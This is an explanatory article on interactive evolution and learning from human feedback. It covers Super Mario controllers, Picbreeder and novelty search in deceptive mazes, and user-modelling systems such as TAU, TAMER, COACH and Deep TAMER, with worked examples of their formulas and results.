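*Interactive Super Mario Bros Evolution* concluded that interactive evolution was a viable way to design complex controllers. A year later, however, González de Prado Salas and Risi (2017) wrote in *Interactive Evolution of Complex Behaviours Through Skill Encapsulation* that complex behaviours, especially those made up of several simpler ones, remained difficult to breed by ordinary selection.

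Mario can lose an old skill while a player is breeding a new one. A player might spend ten generations getting Mario to jump over pits and then start selecting for attacks on enemies. Mutations keep changing all the connections, including the ones that make him jump at pits. If the current level has few pits, the player may not notice that he has lost the old skill.

González de Prado Salas and Risi combined interactive selection with an existing method called ESP, for encapsulation, syllabus and pandemonium. The syllabus is a series of smaller tasks that lead up to the full one. Encapsulation stores a learned skill so that later evolution can switch it on without altering it. Pandemonium settles conflicts when several skills compete for control of the same body. In Mario, a player could breed pit-jumping first, store it, breed attacking separately, and then breed a controller that chooses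 between them.

They report that the combined method solved complex control problems that were difficult for a conventional fitness-based approach. In this method, the person both chooses behaviours and decides how to divide up the task. Dividing up the task may account for much of the benefit. Karpov's students also did best on the four-target task when they could break it into stages, and there a formula selected the behaviours.

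### Sharing the work between players

When one person's patience runs out, other people can also continue the work. *Collaborative interactive evolution in minecraft* (2018) describes an online system in which people bred behaviours for Minecraft, a game set in a world made of blocks, and could start from what others had already bred. Picbreeder had earlier done the same with pictures. The Minecraft task was to get through a maze, and the results suggested that people could solve it together, although it was difficult for one person alone.

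If each user breeds 15 generations before stopping, a chain of four users can reach generation 60. Branching may matter more than the length of the chain. A player working alone on a behaviour that always gets stuck at the same corner has to continue with it or start again. On a shared site, another user can return to an earlier version and breed it in a different direction, and later users can choose whichever branch looks more promising.

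Everyone can agree on whether an agent has solved a maze, because a maze has an exit. Sharing would be harder with a goal like "funny", because the next user may have a different sense of humour and breed out what the previous user was trying to develop. That would hinder someone with a fixed goal, but it would probably make the collection more varied.

### Giving the player better candidates

The first few generations of breeding are often the dullest, because random networks mostly play badly. Designers can avoid this by making sure the starting candidates are reasonable. *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) did this for Mario levels and for rooms in Zelda, an adventure game, rather than for controllers. It used a generative adversarial network, a neural network that learns to produce new examples resembling its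 training data, to turn a list of numbers into a level. Evolution changes only the list, so most mutations should still produce something that looks like part of the game.

The user sees 20 pictures of levels and can choose several as parents. The program copies the parents unchanged into the next generation, so the user cannot lose a favourite to a bad mutation. It fills the remaining places with their offspring, each of which has a 50% chance of coming from crossover. Judging levels is quicker than judging behaviours, because a person can take in a picture of a level at a glance but has to wait to see what Mario will do.

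Even with good candidates, the search can settle in a region where all the levels are similar and further mutations do not lead out of it. One remedy is to start again and hope for a better run, but the user then loses all the choices made so far.

*MarioMix* (2021) brought the idea of better candidates back to Mario's behaviour, but replaced breeding with reinforcement learning. Users still watch clips of Mario playing in different styles and say what they like. Instead of mutating a favourite, the program uses their answers to mix policies with different playstyles. For example, a user might like how one policy deals with enemies and how another crosses gaps. This should spare people from watching many failures, and the clips can show real differences in style from the start. But the user depends more on the policies that go into the mixture. Breeding can occasionally produce a way of moving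 that nobody had thought of, such as the backward retreat in NERO, and mixing existing styles is less likely to do that.

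## When does human selection find what an automatic score misses?

In Super Mario, people tend to pick the same candidates as a distance score would, because moving forward helps with almost any goal. In other tasks, the highest-scoring candidates can be the wrong ones to breed from. An automatic search may then fail even though its score describes the goal correctly, and a person may do better by keeping a low-scoring candidate that looks promising.

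### Deception in a maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied this problem with a simulated robot that has to drive through a maze in a fixed time. Six sensors measure the distance to the walls and four show the rough direction of the goal. A neural network evolved with NEAT turns these readings into steering and speed, and it never receives a map. The fitness function is

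*f* = *b* − *d*

where *d* is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out, and *b* is a constant that keeps the score positive.

This score can reward robots for going the wrong way, because the maze has dead ends that stop close to the goal, on the wrong side of a wall. Suppose one dead end is 30 units from the goal, while the real route first leads to a corner 120 units away. If *b* is 300, a robot in the dead end scores 270 and a robot at the corner scores 180. Evolution keeps the first robot and removes the second, although only the second is on the route to the goal. After enough generations, most of the population ends up in the dead end.

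This score is deceptive because the candidates that score better lead the search away from the solution. On the harder of two mazes, evolution with this score succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs, while choosing parents at random succeeded in 4.

A designer could reward the robot for reaching the corner, but would first have to know that the corner matters. This is easy to see in a maze drawn on paper, but it is much harder to know what to reward when the task is to make a two-legged robot walk. A robot that swings its legs well but falls over may be a better parent than one that throws itself forward and lands further away.

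### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley's solution was to ignore the goal. Novelty search, which they had introduced in 2008, gives each candidate a score for behaving differently from the others. It compares the candidate with the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The score is called sparseness:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ<sub>1</sub>) + dist(*x*, μ<sub>2</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, μ<sub>*k*</sub>)]

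where μ<sub>1</sub> to μ<sub>*k*</sub> are the *k* behaviours nearest to *x*. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is simply the place where it stops.

With *k* = 3, the first robot in the example above has a sparseness of 2, because the dead end is crowded and the three nearest stopping places are 1, 2 and 3 units away. The second robot has a sparseness of 25, because few robots have reached the corner and its three nearest neighbours are 20, 25 and 30 units away. Novelty search therefore breeds from the second robot. The maze experiments used squared distances, which would not change the order here. Once many robots have reached the corner, the search favours robots that get past it.

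Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs. On the easier maze, novelty search and the distance score both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations (trials of a single robot), compared with 56,334 for the distance score. Deception alone therefore doesn't justify involving a person, because a different automatic score can sometimes overcome it.

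Novelty search has its own weakness, which Lehman and Stanley showed by removing two of the maze's outer walls. A robot could then do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction outside the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the distance score solved it in 2. A person would presumably have quickly stopped breeding from robots that wandered off.

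### What did Picbreeder's users find?

Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures, had no overall goal either. In the doctoral dissertation *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution of Control Behaviors*, Woolley (2012) explains how it worked. A small neural network drew each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's shade. Some of the network's nodes used functions that easily produce regular patterns, such as a bell curve, which makes a picture symmetrical because the curve is the same on both sides of its peak.

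The user chose one or more parents from 15 pictures, and NEAT produced the next 15. By May 2012 the site had more than 8,000 published pictures, including a skull that took 74 generations and a car that took 106. Several users in turn bred each of these two pictures, continuing one another's work.

These pictures looked little like their ancestors. The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces a car on the site back through a frog, an eye and a face. Users kept the earlier pictures because they liked them, and didn't need to know what those pictures could lead to.

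### Could the same algorithm find the pictures again?

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, chose six Picbreeder pictures and set them as targets for the same software. A fitness function took the place of the users. It compared each candidate with the target pixel by pixel, looking at the brightness and at how sharply the brightness changed. The program made 20 attempts at each picture, and Woolley's dissertation gives the results:

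| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The program had not come close to reproducing the Skull after 30,000 generations. Even when it succeeded with other images, the networks were clumsy: the re-evolved Crescent networks had 26 connections on average, compared with 7 in the original, apparently because evolution had patched the picture together piece by piece.

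To check whether the fitness function was badly chosen, Woolley gave the program the correct network layout for the simplest picture, so that it only had to find five weights. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, which suggests that the fitness function was not the problem. Woolley also argues that a better measure of resemblance would have made things worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and a stricter comparison would have given them even lower scores.

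But the program and the users had different tasks. The program had to produce one particular picture, while the users published whatever they liked and the researchers chose their targets afterwards from thousands of results. Woolley acknowledges that a person who tried to breed the Skull again from scratch would find it virtually impossible, and that users who arrived with a fixed picture in mind often found the site frustrating. So the experiment shows that users reached the Skull through pictures that a program selecting for resemblance to it would have discarded, but not that people are better than a formula at reaching a given target.

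It also does not show that automatic methods cannot produce the pictures. Earle and colleagues point out that evolution does better at these targets when it also keeps a varied collection of candidates, and that gradient descent works well. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, repeatedly changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

Someone trying to breed a Mario who collects every coin is in the same position as a Picbreeder visitor who wants a picture of a skull. They might do better to keep a Mario who does something else interesting and see where it leads. But such detours take longer with agents, because behaviours take longer to judge than pictures. Most agents, unlike pictures, also have a task they can fail at.

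### Combining a person with novelty search

Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, tested human selection on agents with a fixed goal. In the same two mazes, they combined a person's choices with both kinds of automatic search. Each generation had 12 robots, and the program showed each robot's path as a trail on the map. The user selected the promising robots and then chose one of three operations.

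"Step" bred the next 12 robots directly from the selected ones. "Novelty" started a novelty search in the background from a pool of 250 variations on the selected robots. The search ran until it had found enough new behaviours to fill the screen, counting a behaviour as new only if it had not yet appeared in the session. "Optimise" evolved the selected robots with the ordinary distance score until one of them reached the goal or the user stopped it. A user could therefore explore with novelty search, choose which robots to develop, and switch to the distance score once no dead end lay in the way.

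Six people did the selecting. All were familiar with evolutionary algorithms and novelty search, but none were the researchers. Each solved both mazes five times, giving 30 runs per maze. They could start again if they got stuck, but the trials they had already used still counted.

Woolley and Stanley compared these runs with four alternatives, also using 30 runs per maze. In one, five people could use "step" and "optimise" but not "novelty". The other three were automatic: novelty search, the distance score, and a score that rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route. The table shows the average number of evaluations per solution.

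| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Person with all three operations | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Person without "novelty" | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Waypoint score | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Distance score | 55,066 | only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

Woolley and Stanley describe the combination as three to four times faster than novelty search alone. By these averages, it needed 3.3 times fewer evaluations on the medium maze and 4.5 times fewer on the hard one. Even though the computer had to wait while people looked at the robots, users took an average of only 294 seconds on the medium maze and 402 on the hard one, which was 2.8 and 3.5 times faster than novelty search.

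People needed only about 30 choices per solution. They chose "novelty" most often, for 48% of choices on the medium maze and 59% on the hard one. They mostly used it early and saved "optimise" for the end. Without "novelty", they needed about 149 choices on the medium maze and 1,180 on the hard one, and generally could not finish in one sitting.

The advantage over novelty search is large, but the exact ratios are uncertain. On the medium maze, the combined method's standard deviation was 8,068 evaluations, which is more than its average. The 30 runs also came from only six people, so they were not all independent.

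The comparison between the two groups of people has another problem, because they differed in the strength of the "step" mutations as well as in whether they had "novelty". With all three operations available, "step" made small changes to the weights, with a mutation strength of 0.1. For the group without "novelty", Woolley and Stanley set the strength to 0.8 to match the automatic methods. Changes that large may often have ruined a good robot, so the stronger mutations may have caused some of that group's extra work.

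### Did people do better because they could see the maze?

The users could see the whole map, while the distance score contained no information about the walls. Perhaps they were simply reading off the route. Woolley and Stanley included the waypoint score to test this. It was

*f* = *n* + (1 − *d*)

where *n* is the number of waypoints the robot has passed and *d* is the fraction of the way it still has to go to the next one. A robot that has passed two waypoints and has 30% of the next stretch left scores 2 + 0.7 = 2.7. Driving into a dead end no longer pays.

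People seem to have contributed more than the route, because the waypoint score needed more than three times as many evaluations as they did on both mazes. On the medium maze, it was no better than novelty search. The people without "novelty" could also see the map, but on the hard maze they did only slightly better than the waypoint score.

Woolley and Stanley argue that the correct path through the maze differs from the correct path through the possible networks. One robot may get further than another and still be a worse parent, for example because it looped back on itself in a way that will be hard to correct. A person can see this in the trail. The users' influence also shows in where the robots stopped. Few stopped in the dead ends, and the stopping points clustered tightly at the junctions, where users were apparently waiting for a robot that could turn the corner.

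This answers the simple version of the objection, but users still had more information than the waypoint score captured. They saw the whole trail, and they also decided when to explore and when to optimise, which no automatic method in the experiment could do. A program that knew the waypoints and alternated between novelty search and optimisation might have matched the users, in which case the switching would explain much of their success.

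Progress in a maze is also unusually easy to judge, because anyone looking from above can see what counts as progress. Woolley's dissertation therefore includes a test on a simulated octopus arm that has to reach for targets, a task where no map shows the route. Woolley reports that human guidance sped up evolution there too.

### What is inside a Picbreeder network?

The bloated Crescents suggested that how a network is produced affects how it works inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* by making a copy of the Skull. They took a network with the original's layout, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent until its picture looked identical.

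These networks are unusually easy to inspect because a researcher can draw each node's response to every pixel as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and some nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The copy shows no symmetry until its last layer, and many of its nodes show patterns that look nothing like a skull. Changing a single weight in the original could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the copy distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the original's organisation a unified factored representation and the copy's a fractured entangled representation.

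They think the order of discovery matters. The Skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a face, so every later feature built on that symmetry. Selection by eye may also favour well-organised networks more directly, since people keep breeding from a picture when its offspring look good, and these networks have more good-looking offspring.

Kumar and colleagues examined three pictures closely and do not claim that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks. They say that NEAT starts with small networks, which may also have contributed. However, the pictures re-evolved in 2011 also came from NEAT, and their networks were still bloated, which suggests that the lack of a fixed target mattered more.

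A well-organised network would help a player who likes how Mario moves but wants higher jumps, because a small mutation could change the jump and leave the rest alone. Similarly, Mario tends to lose old skills while the player breeds new ones. Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied a version of this problem in pictures in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained networks on only one part of a picture, for example to open the Skull's mouth and then close it, repeated this 30 times, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture.

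The Picbreeder networks forgot less than the gradient-trained ones in all four tests of this kind. But when the researchers trained the networks on the Skull with an arbitrary X painted on one side, both kinds forgot a great deal. Good organisation seems to protect a network only when the new task fits what it has already learned. These networks draw pictures, so it is not yet clear whether agents bred by people have the same advantage.

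### Do the selectors have to be people?

Even if Picbreeder's networks are better organised, human selection may not be the only way to get such networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the internal activity of the first, and penalised the first whenever its activity was hard to compress. Gradient descent then produced a network that drew a butterfly and had much more regular internal patterns. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent produced solutions built from reusable parts only in networks with certain depths and connections, and fractured solutions otherwise.

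Replacing people as explorers has been harder. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder so that vision-language models, which handle both images and text, chose the pictures. In each session, they saw 15 pictures at a time, bred them for 20 generations, and published to a shared collection. The models found recognisable objects, but Earle and colleagues judged the human collection more diverse and evocative.

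The models also took smaller steps. One of their cars came from a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament, whereas the human lineage went from a frog to a car. In the standard set-up, the models' choices added very little visual variety. Their collections scored 0.614 on a measure of it, and collections made by acting at random scored 0.610. Picbreeder's users naturally differed from one another, and when the researchers gave the models up to 1,000 different personalities, the score rose to 0.665, though the collections also contained more noisy, nondescript pictures.

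### Learning what people consider different

Novelty search also depends on human judgement, because someone has to define the distance between two behaviours. Comparing robots by where they stopped worked well in the maze. When Lehman and Stanley instead compared them by their distance from the goal in 2011, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots on opposite sides of the goal counted as the same if they were equally far from it. Nobody knows what to measure for a goal like "move in a funny way".

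Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, proposed learning the measure from people. Quality diversity algorithms look for a collection of solutions that are both good and different from one another. The one that Ding and colleagues used, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution it finds for each cell. In their method, a judge looks at three solutions and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. A program then learns to place solutions in a space where the distances agree with these answers. If the judge picks the second, the program tries to reduce

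*L* = max(0, *m* + *D*<sub>12</sub> − *D*<sub>13</sub>)

where *D*<sub>12</sub> and *D*<sub>13</sub> are the distances from the first solution to the other two, and *m* is a safety margin. Suppose that *m* = 1, *D*<sub>12</sub> = 3 and *D*<sub>13</sub> = 2. The program has placed the wrong pair close together, and *L* = 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. If training changes the distances to 1 and 2.5, the sum is negative, *L* falls to 0 and this answer requires no further change. The dimensions of the learned space then define the cells. As the search finds better solutions, the program asks about those too, because judgements about early, mostly poor solutions may not apply to them.

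On a robot arm and a deceptive maze, the learned measures worked about as well as hand-written ones, and better than measures that programs derived from the data without feedback. Similarity judgements can therefore recover a measure that designers already know. Generating images from text was the more relevant test for hard-to-define goals, and there the method produced more varied images and people preferred the results. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also combined a similar method with MAP-Elites, and found solutions that were more diverse by human standards than those found without feedback.

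In Ding and colleagues' method, people define only what counts as different. A separate formula determines the best solution in each cell, so a designer who wants a varied set of funny walks still needs a way to score how funny each one is.

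## How can a program learn to predict its human judge?

Automatic evolution typically needs tens of thousands of evaluations to produce anything interesting, according to Hornby and Bongard in *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models* (2012). A person can usually say which of two walks is funnier, but can't make that many comparisons. Users tire after 10 or 20 generations, a limit that Takagi also reports, and fatigue keeps each generation small too, especially when people have to watch recordings one after another and remember them.

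One way round the limit is to pay people. In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets* (2013), Lehman and Miikkulainen bought judgements on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. A worker earned five cents for rating nine pictures from one to five. Five workers rated each generation, so a run of ten generations cost $2.50. Averaging the ratings favoured mediocre pictures, because the most interesting ones divided opinion. The researchers therefore counted how many workers gave each picture their highest rating.

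726 workers completed 2,300 tasks. Most of those who judged the evolving pictures did only one task, so they had no time to get tired, but they also could not steer the pictures towards a goal of their own. At these rates, judging 50,000 pictures would cost about $1,400. If five people watched each of 50,000 one-minute recordings of agents instead, the viewing would take more than 4,000 hours in total.

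A program can learn from the judgements a person has already made and predict the rest. Takagi counted 16 papers published up to 2000 on attempts to predict users' ratings.

### The Approximate User

Hornby and Bongard called their system The Approximate User, or TAU. The user selects the best designs from a grid, as in ordinary breeding. TAU stores each choice as arrows in a graph from the preferred design to the ones the user passed over.

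Suppose the first screen shows A, B, C and D, and the user picks A. The graph now has three arrows, from A to each of the others. The next screen shows B again with three new designs, E, F and G, and the user picks B, which adds three more arrows. TAU assumes that preferences are transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than E, then A is better than E. It can therefore also rank A above E, F and G, which the user never saw alongside A, making nine pairs from two choices. The gain grows with the graph, so if ten designs form a single chain from best to worst, nine stated preferences imply 45 pairs in total.

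TAU uses these pairs to train a model of the user, and Hornby and Bongard compared two kinds. The comparator takes measurements of two designs and predicts which one the user would prefer. The fitness predictor scores a single design. To get scores to train on, the program sorts the graph into layers. It puts every design that nothing beats in the top layer, removes those designs, and repeats this with the rest. In the example, A is in the top layer, B, C and D are in the second, and E, F and G are in the third. The predictor thus learns that C is better than E, although no choice implies this.

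Both kinds of model combine the predictions of three small neural networks. The networks start from different random weights, so they are likely to make different mistakes on unfamiliar designs, and their combined prediction should be more reliable than that of a single network.

TAU then runs an ordinary evolutionary search, using the model instead of the user to evaluate designs. With 15 designs on the screen, TAU evolves a population of 75 for 25 generations before showing the user new ones, so the model can make nearly 1,900 evaluations for every 15 designs the user looks at. The user then chooses again, and TAU adds these choices to the graph and trains a new model.

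Hornby and Bongard tested TAU on drawing a square from four connected lines. A program standing in for the user scored each drawing by how nearly the ends met, how equal the sides were and how close the angles were to 90 degrees. It then selected the best drawing and up to two others that scored almost as well. The table gives the results of 250 runs per method on the 15-design grid, with the number of rounds averaged over successful runs.

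| Method | Reached 95% of a perfect score | Rounds | Reached 99% | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breeding | 44% of runs | 63 | 3% of runs | 69 |
| TAU with fitness predictor | 70% | 43 | 46% | 46 |
| TAU with comparator | 96% | 23 | 84% | 25 |

Hornby and Bongard describe this as up to 2.7 times faster and 15 times more reliable. The comparator may have done better because it trained only on pairs that followed from the user's choices, whereas the layers added other pairs that did not.

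The test was easier than predicting a person's judgement of an agent would be. The networks received the relative lengths of the sides and the angles between them, which is most of what the simulated user measured. To model taste in Mario's behaviour, someone would first have to decide what to measure in a recording. The simulated user also could not get bored, and even with the comparator, a successful run took an average of 23 rounds to reach 95%, more than Takagi's usual maximum for a person.

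The simulated user's preferences also never changed. A real user might prefer design A to B, B to C, and later C to A. Transitivity would then imply that each design is better than the other two, so the layering procedure would never find one among them that nothing beats.

### What if the judge makes mistakes?

Takagi reported simulations in which ordinary fluctuations in people's ratings did little harm to interactive evolution. A bad choice usually sets the search back about a generation, and the user can correct it with the next choice. A program that builds on every past answer may be more vulnerable to such errors.

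*A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization* (Powers, Pell and Bongard, 2020) tests a system that sorts candidates into a tree by comparing them in pairs. The system compares each new candidate with the one at the top, moves it left or right according to the answer, and repeats this down the tree until the candidate reaches an empty place. The candidate's final position determines the score that the search receives. The researchers tried the system with 13 search methods on 24 mathematical test functions, again using simulated judges.

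When the judges were always right, the system did at least as well as direct access to the function in almost every case. When they were wrong 5% of the time, it did significantly worse in 34% of cases. Each search tried 5,000 candidates, and placing one in a balanced tree of that size takes about 12 comparisons. A judge who is right 95% of the time gets all 12 right with probability 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.54. Later comparisons don't correct an error made near the top of the tree.

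These judges were as likely to err on an obvious comparison as on a close one, which is probably too pessimistic. A trained model should also be less affected by errors than a tree, because it fits many answers at once and one wrong answer need not determine a candidate's final position.

### Adding a predicted judge to a score

Bongard and Hornby (2013), in *Combining fitness-based search and user modeling in evolutionary robotics*, moved from drawings to simulated robots and kept the fitness function alongside the model of the user. Hornby and Bongard (2015), in *Rapid Human-Computer Interactive Conceptual Design of Mobile and Manipulative Robot Systems*, give the example of a robot that has to get round a barrier to reach an object. A score based on distance leads it straight to the barrier, where it stops. A user who sees this can prefer robots that head for the barrier's edge, and the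 model learns from those preferences how to score new robots.

The search treats fitness and the preference predicted by the user model as separate objectives instead of adding them together. It solved a deceptive task faster with both objectives than with either alone. This agrees with the maze experiments of Woolley and Stanley, where people also did best by combining their own choices with automatic search. Here, though, the program could keep applying the user's judgement between choices.

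Hornby and Bongard extended the method to two users. The program trains a separate model on each user's preferences and a third on both sets together. If the joint model makes fewer errors, the users probably want the same thing, and the search uses that model, which had up to twice as much training data. If it makes more errors, the search uses the two separate models to look for robots that at least one user would like. Two users working together did better than the same two working separately, although programs again simulated the users in this test.

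### What do Mario players enjoy?

In *Modeling Player Experience in Super Mario Bros* (2009), Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis used data from real people to model players' feelings. They made 16 versions of a level in Infinite Mario by varying the number, width and spacing of the gaps and by making players turn round partway in some versions. Each of 120 people played two pairs of games, for a total of 480 sessions. After each pair, they said which game was more fun, more challenging or more frustrating, or answered "both" or "neither".

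The model was a single artificial neuron that turned measurements of a session into a score. The researchers evolved its weights to give the higher score to whichever game the player had chosen. The best model for fun used three measurements, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

score = 4.9 × (time spent moving left) + 0.9 × (share of kills made by stomping) − 3.9 × (share of the level that runs leftwards)

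Suppose that neither level runs leftwards. A player who scores 0.3 for moving left and 0.5 for stomping gets 1.92, and one who scores 0.1 and 0.8 gets 1.21, so the model predicts that the first session was more fun. (The published model also passes the result through a sigmoid function, which does not change the order.)

On sessions outside the training data, the models predicted which of two games a player found more fun with 69.18% accuracy. Accuracy was 77.77% for challenge and 88.66% for frustration, and guessing would be right half the time. The real figures may be a little lower, because the researchers chose the measurements that gave the best results on these same tests. The figure for fun is also uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, because only 161 pairs of games produced a clear preference.

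Frustration was easy to recognise from signs such as time spent standing still and a short last life. Standing still raised predicted frustration but lowered predicted challenge, so the models had learned to distinguish two feelings that a designer might easily confuse.

Pedersen and colleagues modelled people's taste in levels, not agents, and wanted to use the models as fitness functions for generating levels. But fun depended mostly on how the person had played, which a program cannot measure until someone has tried the level. A model of taste in agents would not have this problem, because the program can run the agent and measure its behaviour before a person sees it.

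### Learning from praise and criticism

In all these systems, people judge finished designs or whole sessions. A trainer who watches an agent live can respond to single actions. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduces TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which learns from this kind of feedback. The trainer presses one key for praise and another for criticism. TAMER learns a function *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts the feedback for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

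TAMER chooses each action using only the feedback it predicts for that action, rather than a sum of future rewards as an ordinary reinforcement learner would. A trainer who praises a move has already considered where it leads, so the program does not need to work this out.

In its simplest form, *Ĥ* is a weighted sum of features *f<sub>i</sub>* of the situation and the action. After feedback *h*, each weight changes by

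Δ*w<sub>i</sub>* = α (*h* − *Ĥ*) *f<sub>i</sub>*

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose that one feature in Tetris counts the holes a piece leaves beneath it, and its weight is 0. The agent leaves two holes and the trainer presses the key for criticism, so *h* = −1. With α = 0.1, the weight becomes 0.1 × (−1 − 0) × 2 = −0.2. The model now predicts −0.6 for a placement that leaves three holes and 0 for one that leaves none. A single press has changed how the agent ranks many placements the trainer has never commented on.

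TAMER learns nothing from the trainer's silence, since the trainer may be satisfied or may have looked away. In fast games, the agent has already done something else by the time the trainer reacts, so TAMER divides the credit among recent actions according to how long people usually take to respond. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a steep hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed a delay of between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value equally likely. An action that began 0.45 seconds before the key press and ended 0.30 seconds before it therefore gets 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

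After two practice runs, nine people trained Tetris agents. By the third game, their agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines. One of the quicker automatic methods cleared about 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. But a genetic algorithm that learned nothing in its first 500 games eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not improve.

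With human feedback, the agent thus improved very quickly at first but levelled off at a low standard of play. The simple model may have been part of the reason, but a trainer can also teach only the differences they can see. Two placements that both look sensible will get the same praise, even if one leads to a much longer game.

### Does the same action always get the same feedback?

TAMER treats each key press as a sample of a fixed function, although Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this suspicion on Mechanical Turk. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. They rated every step on a slider from −50, representing a mild electric shock, to +50, representing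 praise and treats.

The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, it walked through the green squares, took an unnecessary detour, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, it took the detour in every group. If feedback depended only on the action, the first step of this round should have received the same rating in all three groups.

It did not, and MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

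*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *Q* is the expected total reward after taking the action, and *V* is the expected total if the agent behaves as usual. The last column of the table shows this calculation with invented values of 1 for the route through the green, 6 for the detour and 10 for the best route.

| What the dog did before | Average rating of the same step | Advantage of the detour |
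|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green | +9.8 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | 6 − 10 = −4 |

All but the middle row fit the formula. A dog that keeps taking the same detour has an advantage of zero, yet people punished it at least as much as the dog that had got worse, perhaps because they were losing patience. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's current policy, but weaker evidence that feedback follows this formula.

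MacGlashan and colleagues based an algorithm on the formula, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). COACH does not predict feedback at all. If the trainer praises an action, it changes the policy's parameters θ to make the action more probable, and criticism makes it less probable:

Δθ = α *f* ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

where *f* is the feedback, π(*s*, *a*) is the probability of the action, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to increase it.

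The difference matters when praise tapers off. In a test with a wheeled robot, the researchers used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed. The trainer gave it one more small reward, and under TAMER the robot drove off. If TAMER predicts 10 for staying and 5 for driving, a reward of 1 is far below its prediction for staying, so it lowers that prediction. Once the prediction falls below 5, the robot drives. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

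The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. The comparison somewhat favours COACH, because the trainer was one of the researchers and used strategies that COACH was designed for. COACH also keeps no record of what the trainer likes, so learning stops when the trainer leaves. A model of the judge could continue to score new behaviour.

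In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed that COACH can end up with a poor policy, despite the "convergent" in its name. This can happen with each of the three kinds of feedback they analysed: on whether the action fits the desired policy, on its immediate reward, or on its advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three.

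### From a few features to the whole screen

TAMER's weighted sum works only if someone supplies useful features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the sum with a deep neural network, one with many layers, and trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling directly from the screen. Two successive frames contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a network to learn to interpret from a few minutes of feedback. So before anyone gave feedback, the researchers trained one part of the network to compress the frames into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct them. Human feedback then had to train only a small network that took those 100 numbers as input.

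They also stored every piece of feedback and trained on it repeatedly. The network reduced the error

*w* × (*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) − *h*)²

where *w* is the probability that the trainer meant this action. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the decision that mattered. A delay curve suggested in the original TAMER work gave such early actions hardly any credit, and agents learned better when the researchers spread the credit evenly over about four seconds.

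Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 signals. Every agent ended up playing at least as well as its trainer, and six played better. On average, the agents passed their trainers after seven minutes and a professional games tester after 15. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods of the time learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, and had failed at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps. TAMER with its original weighted sum also failed.

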